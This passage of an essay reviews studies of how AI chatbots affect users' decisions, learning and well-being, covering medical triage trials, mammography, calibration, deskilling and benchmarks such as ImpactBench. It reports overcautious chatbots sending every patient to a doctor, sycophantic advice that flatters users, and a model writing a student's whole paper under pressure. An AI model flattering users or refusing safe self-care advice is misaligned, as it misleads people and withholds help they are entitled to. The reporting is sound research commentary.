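Bean and colleagues tracked the information exchanged in whole conversations with members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, and listed the conditions they had considered.

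When GPT-4o worked alone from the full text, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. In conversation with participants, it mentioned one only 65.7% of the time, and fewer than 34.5% of those participants' final answers included one. About half of this drop occurred before GPT-4o gave its advice, and the rest between that advice and the participants' answers.

Much of the first loss happened because users left out information. In the conversations the researchers read closely, 16 users began with an incomplete message, and only 7 of them mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt the chatbot to suggest anything else.

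The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot recommended calling part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

The second loss happened because users were bad at choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than the roughly 34% expected if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

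The gap was smaller for the question of what to do, mainly because the chatbots were less accurate on that question. On their own, they chose the right option 56.3% of the time, while their users chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. The 56.3% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance than the 94.9% the chatbots scored on naming conditions. The 94.9% is also a generous measure, because the chatbots needed to name only one relevant condition, however many irrelevant ones they included.

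Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the chatbots 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When they replaced the participants with AI models playing the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did well on different scenarios from real people, so testers couldn't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount.

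The trial was limited because its participants were acting out a scenario for £2.25, and nobody's health depended on the answer. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. The three chatbots also date from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested often asked the patient for more information.

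### Trials with newer models

There is much less evidence about how people do with newer models. Tan and colleagues tested chatbots, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with people who wanted to prepare for their own medical appointment. The step-by-step version, which came in a standard and a more concise form, asked patients about their situation, explained what would probably happen at the visit, and helped them decide what to ask. Clinicians rated 67.2% of its completed sessions as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% for the version with minimal instructions. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the instructions about how to conduct the conversation.

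However, this trial can't show whether using a chatbot was better than not using one, since everyone had a chatbot. Users abandoned 42% of the conversations before finishing their preparation, and the follow-up survey two weeks later covered only 95 of 866 conversations. We still don't know whether the patients went on to make better decisions.

A trial in China more closely resembles the one by Bean and colleagues. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare an AI chatbot with an ordinary internet search. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registry entry describes only the design.

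People may also struggle to recognize which model is better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers clearly higher for accuracy and completeness, but the laypeople gave all three models similar, favourable ratings. With so few raters the result is only suggestive, but it fits the trouble chatbot users had picking the relevant conditions from a list. People who trust every chatbot equally will benefit if theirs is accurate, but they won't know when to ignore an inaccurate one.

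### Accurate assistance that worked

Accurate AI has helped in other settings, and the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The trial assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to screening without it, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

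The radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. They correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so they didn't find the extra cancers simply by flagging more women. They also had less reading to do.

An interval cancer is one that screening misses and a doctor diagnoses before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rate as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to check that AI-supported screening was not worse by this measure, and the result met that standard. These results measure detection rather than deaths, and some of the extra cancers found with AI might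 never have caused harm.

Chatbot users lost information at steps that hardly exist in this kind of screening. The AI receives the whole image, just as it would in a test, so nobody has to know which details to mention. Under the clinic's procedure, the AI's assessment determines how many radiologists read the scan, and the people who interpret the result read scans professionally.

Even experts don't always benefit much from an accurate AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't. In both studies, the AI alone did better than either group. The Swedish clinics may have succeeded because their procedure used the AI's assessment automatically instead of leaving each radiologist to decide how much to trust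 it. But the trial compared whole screening systems, so it can't show which part made the difference.

### Learning from an AI's confidence

People sometimes have to make similar judgments later without the source, and excellent advice doesn't necessarily prepare them for this. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman et al., 2026) tested whether people could learn to give better probabilities by watching an AI. In the study, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

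The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second, they judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction for each, which was right about 94% of the time. In the third, they judged images with no AI and no feedback, and a better Brier score raised their chance of a $4 bonus.

All participants saw the same AI's predictions, but in three different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore usually close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast". The table gives the calibration error of each display and of the people who saw it, using the squared gaps from Murphy's equation:

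| Display | Error of the display | Users' error before | Users' error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Corrected probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same |
| Words only | not applicable | 0.067 | about the same |

Only the badly calibrated display made its users better calibrated. The novices were much too sure of themselves at the start. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their answers were 10% or below, or 90% or above. The corrected probabilities were also extreme, which was reasonable for an AI that was right 94% of the time but a poor example for novices who were right 70% of the time. The original, badly calibrated probabilities happened to be closer to the confidence that suited the novices.

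In a simplified case, someone who is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure has a calibration error of 0.25² = 0.0625. If they learn to say 90% instead, the error falls to 0.20² = 0.04, which is close to the change in the experiment. They are still far too confident, and the improvement would affect their decisions only when the decision threshold was between 90% and 95%.

The participants also didn't learn which cells were hard to classify; the cautious display only taught people to be less certain in general. All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate, and the group with the original probabilities gained no clear advantage in resolution. Hegeman and colleagues then corrected everyone's calibration and tested whether the later judgments were more informative in Blackwell's sense. They found only a tiny improvement, and it was no larger for people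 who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen only words.

Developers still have reason to calibrate their systems, because someone who trusts an AI's numbers will usually do better with the corrected ones while the AI is available. The researchers suggest keeping the calibrated probability available and telling users when a display has been changed for teaching. Their experiment covered only one task and a single session of about an hour, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other judgments. But the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that improving a source's calibration always improves its users' calibration.

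### Practice with a chatbot and skill without it

A source can also weaken people's skills by doing work they need to practise. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some used a ChatGPT-like chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints without revealing the answer. A control group had only their usual materials, such as textbooks.

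KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without the chatbot. Students who used a tutoring version solved 127% more, but did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to how much students had learned.

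Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", asking for solutions they should have worked out themselves. The tutoring version's results support this explanation, because it gave hints that left students with more of the work. But the ordinary chatbot also often got the problems wrong, while teachers' input helped the tutoring version avoid such mistakes, so some of the harm may have come from bad explanations.

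The study also covered only four 90-minute sessions at one school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students who used a chatbot for a whole year might learn to use it better or fall further behind.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps in the bowel. When doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months after.

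A fall of six percentage points could mean that some patients left with a dangerous polyp still in place. But the study compared two periods and did not randomize exposure to AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

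How much these losses matter depends on whether people will need the skill. Hardly anyone is worse off for having forgotten how to work out square roots by hand, because a calculator is always available. Similarly, a doctor who has AI for every examination could become worse at finding polyps without it and still find more overall. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable, or when the doctor needs the same skill to notice the AI's mistakes. It matters more for students, because they practise mathematics partly to understand the harder mathematics that comes next.

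### What a better model would change

A more accurate model would avoid some of these failures. It would be less likely to tell someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room, or to give a British user an Australian phone number. It might also give more consistent advice.

But this improvement isn't automatic. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study in which researchers at the Technical University of Berlin gave 45 real cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. Accuracy rose quickly at first but has improved only slightly since GPT-4, and the best version was right 74% of the time. GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to the same question in 42% of cases. Later models may be more consistent.

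Most of the errors in the Berlin study came from too much caution. In 70% of the errors, the patient could safely have looked after themselves, but most versions of ChatGPT never recommended self-care. A chatbot that sends everyone to a doctor is as uninformative as the forecaster who gives every patient the base rate. The study included few emergencies, so it provides little evidence about the more dangerous mistake of sending home someone who needs urgent care. More accurate models could reduce both kinds of error, if developers don't choose extra caution to protect themselves.

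Better medical knowledge would help much less when users leave out information. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of attempts when it had the full scenario, so it had almost no room to improve on that test, but it mentioned one in only 67.0% of its conversations. A chatbot can ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned, as Birch does, and a more capable model may choose better questions. But a test that supplies every detail in advance gives developers no reason to improve this skill.

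Even if a chatbot always mentioned the right condition, its users might name that condition only about as often as people without a chatbot. On average, the three chatbots in the trial by Bean and colleagues mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and at most about half as many users named one. If a better chatbot mentioned one every time and users were still as bad at choosing, only about 50% of them would name it. The results imply that up to 48% of the control group named one without a chatbot. To do better, a chatbot would have to present its advice differently, perhaps by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. A better model might do this unprompted, but developers could also ask an existing model to do it.

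Differences between the API and the chat app depend on how companies build their products, so a better model could have the same problem. Companies and testers can deal with it now by testing the app itself.

Greater accuracy could even make it harder for people to learn. A well-calibrated AI becomes more certain as it becomes more accurate, and a perfect one would always say 0% or 100%, so its probabilities would not show a novice which cases are difficult. Students also have less reason to work through a problem themselves when the chatbot is almost never wrong. The tutoring version in Turkey avoided the harm by withholding the answer, which an accuracy test would count as a failure.

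## Well-being and the value of true and false beliefs

A source can give correct answers and help its users make better decisions but still leave them worse off. The balance premise, that no other effect of the source outweighs the gain from better decisions, rules this out. Losing a skill might outweigh that gain. Beliefs can also comfort people, distress them or change how well they do, even when they don't change any decision.

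### Beliefs with effects of their own

Levinstein's case for accuracy assumes that people's credences don't affect the events they are about, and that beliefs don't directly benefit or harm the people who hold them. Both assumptions can fail when people ask about themselves.

A patient's confidence might aid recovery, which would break the assumption that beliefs don't affect the events they are about. Suppose Rosa has had knee surgery and wonders whether she will walk unaided within three months. If her credence is 0.6, her chance is 60%, so she is perfectly calibrated and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If her credence is 0.9, she sleeps better and feels less pain, and her chance rises to 70%. She is then overconfident, and her expected score is slightly worse, at 0.25. If she believes whatever a chatbot tells her, a forecast of 60% will have a better expected score than a forecast of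 90% but leave her less likely to walk unaided.

The higher credence could also leave her worse off if she bases decisions on it. For example, she might give up a ground-floor flat that she should keep unless her chance of walking is above 80%.

An unwanted diagnosis violates the assumption that beliefs don't directly harm people. Suppose Tom, who is 30, gives a chatbot the results of a DNA test to find out about his ancestry. The chatbot correctly adds that he will probably develop an untreatable disease in his sixties. Good's theorem implies that free information can't be expected to make Tom's decisions worse. But if he would live the same way without knowing, the information doesn't improve his decisions either, and he faces thirty years of dread for no benefit. If knowing would lead him to retire early, the knowledge might be worth the dread.

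A flattering self-image can violate both assumptions. Allan Hazlett gives the example of Karen, who overestimates how good she is at tennis. Her belief is pleasant, and the confidence it gives her may improve her game.

### Positive illusions and their critics

Philosophers usually say that a belief like Karen's is epistemically bad even if it is best for her overall. Hazlett (2013) argues in *A Luxury of the Understanding* that such cases are common enough to show that true belief is only sometimes good for the believer. Many people are unrealistically optimistic about their own lives, and Hazlett thinks this often makes them better off, because well-being also depends on satisfaction, motivation and the ability to cope with bad events.

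One could object that this argument works only if well-being consists of feeling good. Hazlett replies that friendship and morality, which most philosophers think contribute to a good life, sometimes require people to think too well of others. A good friend might believe your first novel is better than it is. This is compatible with Gélineau's point about friendship, since a friend can be right about your character in general and still overrate your novel.

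The best-known psychological evidence comes from *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988), which argues that people normally think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. Itargues that these positive illusions help people to be happy and to care about others. Much of its evidence came from experiments in which most college students rated themselves above most of their peers.

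In *Is Realism Really Bad for You?* (2008), the philosopher Neera Badhwar argues that this evidence is weak. Suppose 60% of students think they are happier than 60% of students. The happiest 40% are right, so only 20% of all students have to be wrong. Students also rated themselves higher than observers rated them, but the observers may have been mistaken.

A more serious problem is that Taylor and Brown's comparison group may not have been realists. They compared people who have illusions with depressed people, who were thought to see themselves accurately. But Taylor and Brown later acknowledged that depressed people might be biased against themselves. In that case, as Badhwar says, the evidence shows only that positive illusions are better than negative ones, not that they make people happier than realism does.

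She also doubts people's reports of their own happiness, because those who overrate their abilities may overrate their happiness too. This is less convincing, since it is hard to see how someone who feels happy could be badly wrong about it. Her argument that part of the link is true by definition is more convincing. Thinking that your life is going well and has a bright future is part of being happy, so people who think so are unsurprisingly happier.

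Later research has found a weak link. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2019), in *Self-enhancement and psychological adjustment*, combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 people and found that those with unrealistically positive views of themselves (self-enhancement) tended to be better adjusted, on measures such as life satisfaction and depression. *Self‐enhancement and physical health* gives the correlation as 0.18 when researchers measured these views through self-evaluations and 0.12 when they used evaluations by peers. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. It also doesn't establish the direction of cause, since happiness may lead people to think well of themselves. According to *Adaptive value of positive illusions*, self-enhancement covers more than the illusions Taylor and Brown described.

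A British study linked mistaken optimism to lower well-being. In *Neither an optimist nor a pessimist be*, de Meza and Dawson used 18 years of data on 1,601 people to compare their financial expectations each year with what happened. Long-run well-being was highest among realists. It was 13.5% lower among the most optimistic people and 21.8% lower among the most pessimistic. This study was observational too, so something else about the optimists may explain part of the difference.

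These findings are compatible, because illusions do more harm when people base decisions on them. Someone who expects a pay rise that never comes may borrow too much, while someone who wrongly thinks they are funnier than average may just enjoy parties more. Scientific American's *You Have Superpowers* quotes the psychologist David Dunning asking whether people would want their pilot to be overconfident about handling rough weather. Karen's confidence may help her during a match but ruin her if she leaves her job to turn professional. A chatbot that told her she was brilliant couldn't make sure that she believed it only while playing.

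Badhwar accepts that some truths are better not known, such as the brutal circumstances of an only child's death, if the knowledge would crush the parent and not knowing would do no harm. But she distinguishes a single terrible discovery from a general habit of avoiding unpleasant facts. The habit is likely to cause more grief in the end, because the facts don't go away when people ignore them.

This distinction matters when judging sources that many people use. A developer can't decide what a chatbot should say to one grieving parent without also affecting what it says to others in similar situations. The developer's choice is more like choosing a habit than a single statement, so even a strong case for telling one comforting falsehood is weak support for a chatbot that often tells such falsehoods.

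### Studies that measured well-being

Researchers have recently begun to measure how people feel after using AI systems. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied people's mood after short conversations with an AI (*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*). Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting a friend (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*). Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute studied AI advice about health, careers and relationships (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

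| Study | Participants | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | 527 people | Chatbot or journal | Straight after each topic |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students at three US colleges | App or waiting list | Six weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 people in the UK | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies, both with GPT-4o | Two to three weeks |

In the study by Heffner and colleagues, 334 people talked to a chatbot and 193 wrote about the same topics alone. They then rated how happy they were at that moment, from 0 to 100. For nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing. The benefit was about seven points larger for negative topics, such as guilt or depression, than for positive ones.

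The chatbot tended to match the user's mood but was more positive than the user in 90% of conversations. On negative topics, users' messages became more positive during the conversation. This may comfort users whether or not they have any reason to feel better. People who used the chatbot also spent about five minutes on each topic, compared with about one minute for those who wrote alone, so the extra time may explain some of the difference between the groups.

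Cachia and colleagues found small benefits that lasted longer. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than students on the waiting list. The difference was a third of a standard deviation, which would put the average app user above about 63% of the waiting list. App users also became less lonely and more resilient. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

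The comparison group received nothing in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in a programme that promised to help. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues had a stricter comparison, and its results were less encouraging. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. More than 60% said so even when the advice was about something serious or hard to reverse. But the people who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had talked about their hobbies. Immediately after the conversation they had felt slightly worse, perhaps because they had been thinking about a problem.

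People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who didn't, but this was just as true of those who had only received advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how personal advice from AI compares with no AI. It also provides little evidence about bad advice, because the researchers' software blocked potentially harmful messages, though these made up only 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote.

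None of these studies varied accuracy, so they can't show whether a more accurate chatbot would have made people happier or less happy. Luettgau and colleagues did vary the chatbot's safety instructions, how actionable its advice was and how much it knew about the user. When the chatbot had personal information, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The people who received more personal advice also had slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those who received less personal advice, but no better than people who had discussed hobbies.

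Researchers could test whether a more accurate chatbot benefits its users by giving two groups chatbots with the same manner but different error rates, then measuring the users' decisions and well-being months later. Deliberately giving people a worse chatbot would be hard to justify for serious questions, but researchers could compare an existing model with its more accurate successor.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice to compare replies to posts from a Reddit community where people ask for help with self-discipline. These judges didn't know who had written the replies, and they rated the advice instead of using it. They preferred replies from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the highest-rated human comments. GPT-5 was newer and did better on benchmarks, but GPT-4o's advice scored better on every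 quality except sycophancy, which seemed slightly lower in GPT-5's advice.

### Satisfaction, flattery and expectations

If well-being matters and accuracy doesn't guarantee it, testers could try to score well-being directly. The easiest way is to ask users whether they are satisfied, but a source can satisfy people without doing them any good.

*Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. In their 2025 experiments on disputes between people, users rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more, but the answers also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. An accuracy test could detect that the model was telling people on both sides of a dispute that they were right, but it wouldn't measure the damage to the relationship.

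Flattery may also make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people more often followed advice from conversations in which the chatbot had flattered them. But they did not vary the flattery experimentally, so the people the chatbot flattered may have been more willing to take its advice anyway.

Companies can also raise satisfaction by raising expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first saw a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. They then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

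Before starting the tasks, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but didn't close. The quality of people's work depended on which model they had actually used and was unrelated to how the model had been described to them. Changes in their opinion of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, not on the quality of their work.

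If testers had relied on these ratings, a company could have improved its score by rewriting the description, which would not have made the answers more accurate. Even people who care only about well-being therefore have a good reason to keep a separate accuracy score. Most participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had acted on the advice, and whether that was wise depended partly on whether the advice was right.

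Satisfaction can rise for good reasons too. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, the clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated both kinds of chatbot as similarly safe, but people who used the step-by-step version were more satisfied, more confident about what to ask their doctor and more likely to want to use it again. An accuracy score would probably not have shown this benefit, because the two kinds differed mainly in how they guided the conversation.

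A fall in satisfaction is also hard to interpret. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in healthcare, patients with access to a chatbot were less satisfied, found communication with their doctors less smooth, and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The lower satisfaction could be worth accepting if the chatbot had taught them to question unnecessary prescriptions, but if they went on to ignore good advice, they would be harmed in a way that no test of the chatbot's answers could detect.

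Making a chatbot more pleasant can make it less reliable. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that AI systems that gave "warmer" answers were also more receptive to conspiracy theories. A single score that combined warmth with accuracy could hide this, because a gain in one could offset a loss in the other.

### Withholding the truth for a user's own good

A developer who accepts Hazlett's view might want a chatbot to withhold some truths that would hurt users. This would be paternalistic, because the chatbot would override users' requests for their own benefit. For example, someone who asks how long patients with their illness usually live may want to make a will or say goodbye to people. If the chatbot answers only that everyone is different, it takes that choice away without their knowing.

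A doctor who has known a patient for years might judge well what that patient can bear, but a chatbot may have only a few lines of text to judge from. The company that runs the chatbot also benefits when people enjoy using it, which gives the company an incentive to believe that comforting answers are good for users.

Withholding bad news can also harm people who have nothing to fear. Suppose 10 of every 100 people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have an untreatable disease, and the chatbot can identify them. If it always answers truthfully, the other 90 can stop worrying. Now suppose it also reassures 5 of the 10 because it predicts that they would be happier not knowing. Anyone who knows about this policy and gets a reassuring answer still has a 5 in 95 chance of having the disease, or about 5%. The healthy people lose some peace of mind so that the chatbot can spare those 5 the bad news.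 The company could avoid this by keeping the policy secret, but then everyone's peace of mind would depend on the policy staying secret.

A chatbot still doesn't have to volunteer every painful fact. Badhwar compares unpleasant truths to surgery, which may need a long period of preparation. Before looking at Tom's DNA results, a chatbot could ask whether he wants to hear about untreatable diseases. It would have to ask everyone, because if it asked only people with bad results, they could infer the results from the question. Asking first respects Tom's choice and doesn't require the chatbot to say anything false.

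Hazlett acknowledges that some people value true belief as such and always want the truth, even when it won't do them any good. His view implies that they are mistaken about what is valuable, yet he finds it implausible that they should stop valuing it. A developer who agreed with him about the value of truth would still have a strong reason to give these people the truth, because it concerns their own lives.

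Accuracy is also easier to measure than well-being. Testers can often agree on whether a chatbot is right about a drug interaction even if one thinks a good life is a contented one and another thinks it is a life of achievement. Physicians can still disagree about the right level of care for a patient, and testers have to choose which questions to ask. But to score well-being, testers have to settle all of that and also decide what well-being is.

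### ImpactBench

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to measure chatbots' psychological, physical and social effects on users. They drew on 26 benchmarks to create 809 criteria for how a chatbot should behave. Of these, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery.

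Each test is a conversation of up to six turns in which one AI model plays a teenager or an adult and pressures the chatbot to fail. Another model judges whether the behaviour being tested occurred. In 48,540 simulated conversations, ten models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning, where they showed helpful behaviour in 45.9% of conversations and avoided harmful behaviour in 16.3%. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, these figures don't measure how often the same behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

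An accuracy test would miss many of these failures because they don't depend on getting a fact wrong. In one conversation, a student with a deadline pressed Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a psychology paper, and the model eventually wrote all of it. In another, Gemini 3.7 Flash told someone who was upset with their sister that the model was a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

Some of ImpactBench's criteria are open to dispute. When a simulated user deciding whether to move for a new job demanded a definite answer, GPT-5.6 Terra told them to turn down the offer. ImpactBench counts this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. But Bean and colleagues found that people often choose badly from a list of possibilities, and Birch helps its users by ending with a single instruction. ImpactBench also penalizes chatbots for giving medical diagnoses, while the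 trial by Bean and colleagues counted a chatbot's naming a relevant condition as a success.

When several experts judged the same conversations on four criteria, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. They agreed least about whether a chatbot had given a learner the right kind of support. Where the researchers could compare the AI judge with a majority of experts, it agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases.

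The rankings also depend on how the results are weighted. When every conversation has equal weight, GPT-5.6 Luna scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5 at avoiding harmful behaviour (66.3% to 63.6%). When every benchmark has equal weight, Claude Sonnet 5 scores higher (59.3% to 58.5%). Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that no single idea of human flourishing is universally accepted, and they let people examine each area's results separately instead of relying on one total.

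The ImpactBench paper says the benchmark measures "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". A chatbot that passes a test of supporting independence has behaved in a way that experts think is good for people, but the test doesn't measure whether real users become more independent. Some of the criteria have support from earlier research with real users. But simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the trial by Bean and colleagues, and the same could be true of simulated teenagers asking for help with an essay. Researchers could check whether people who use a high-scoring chatbot for several months learn more, or feel less lonely, than people who use a low-scoring one.
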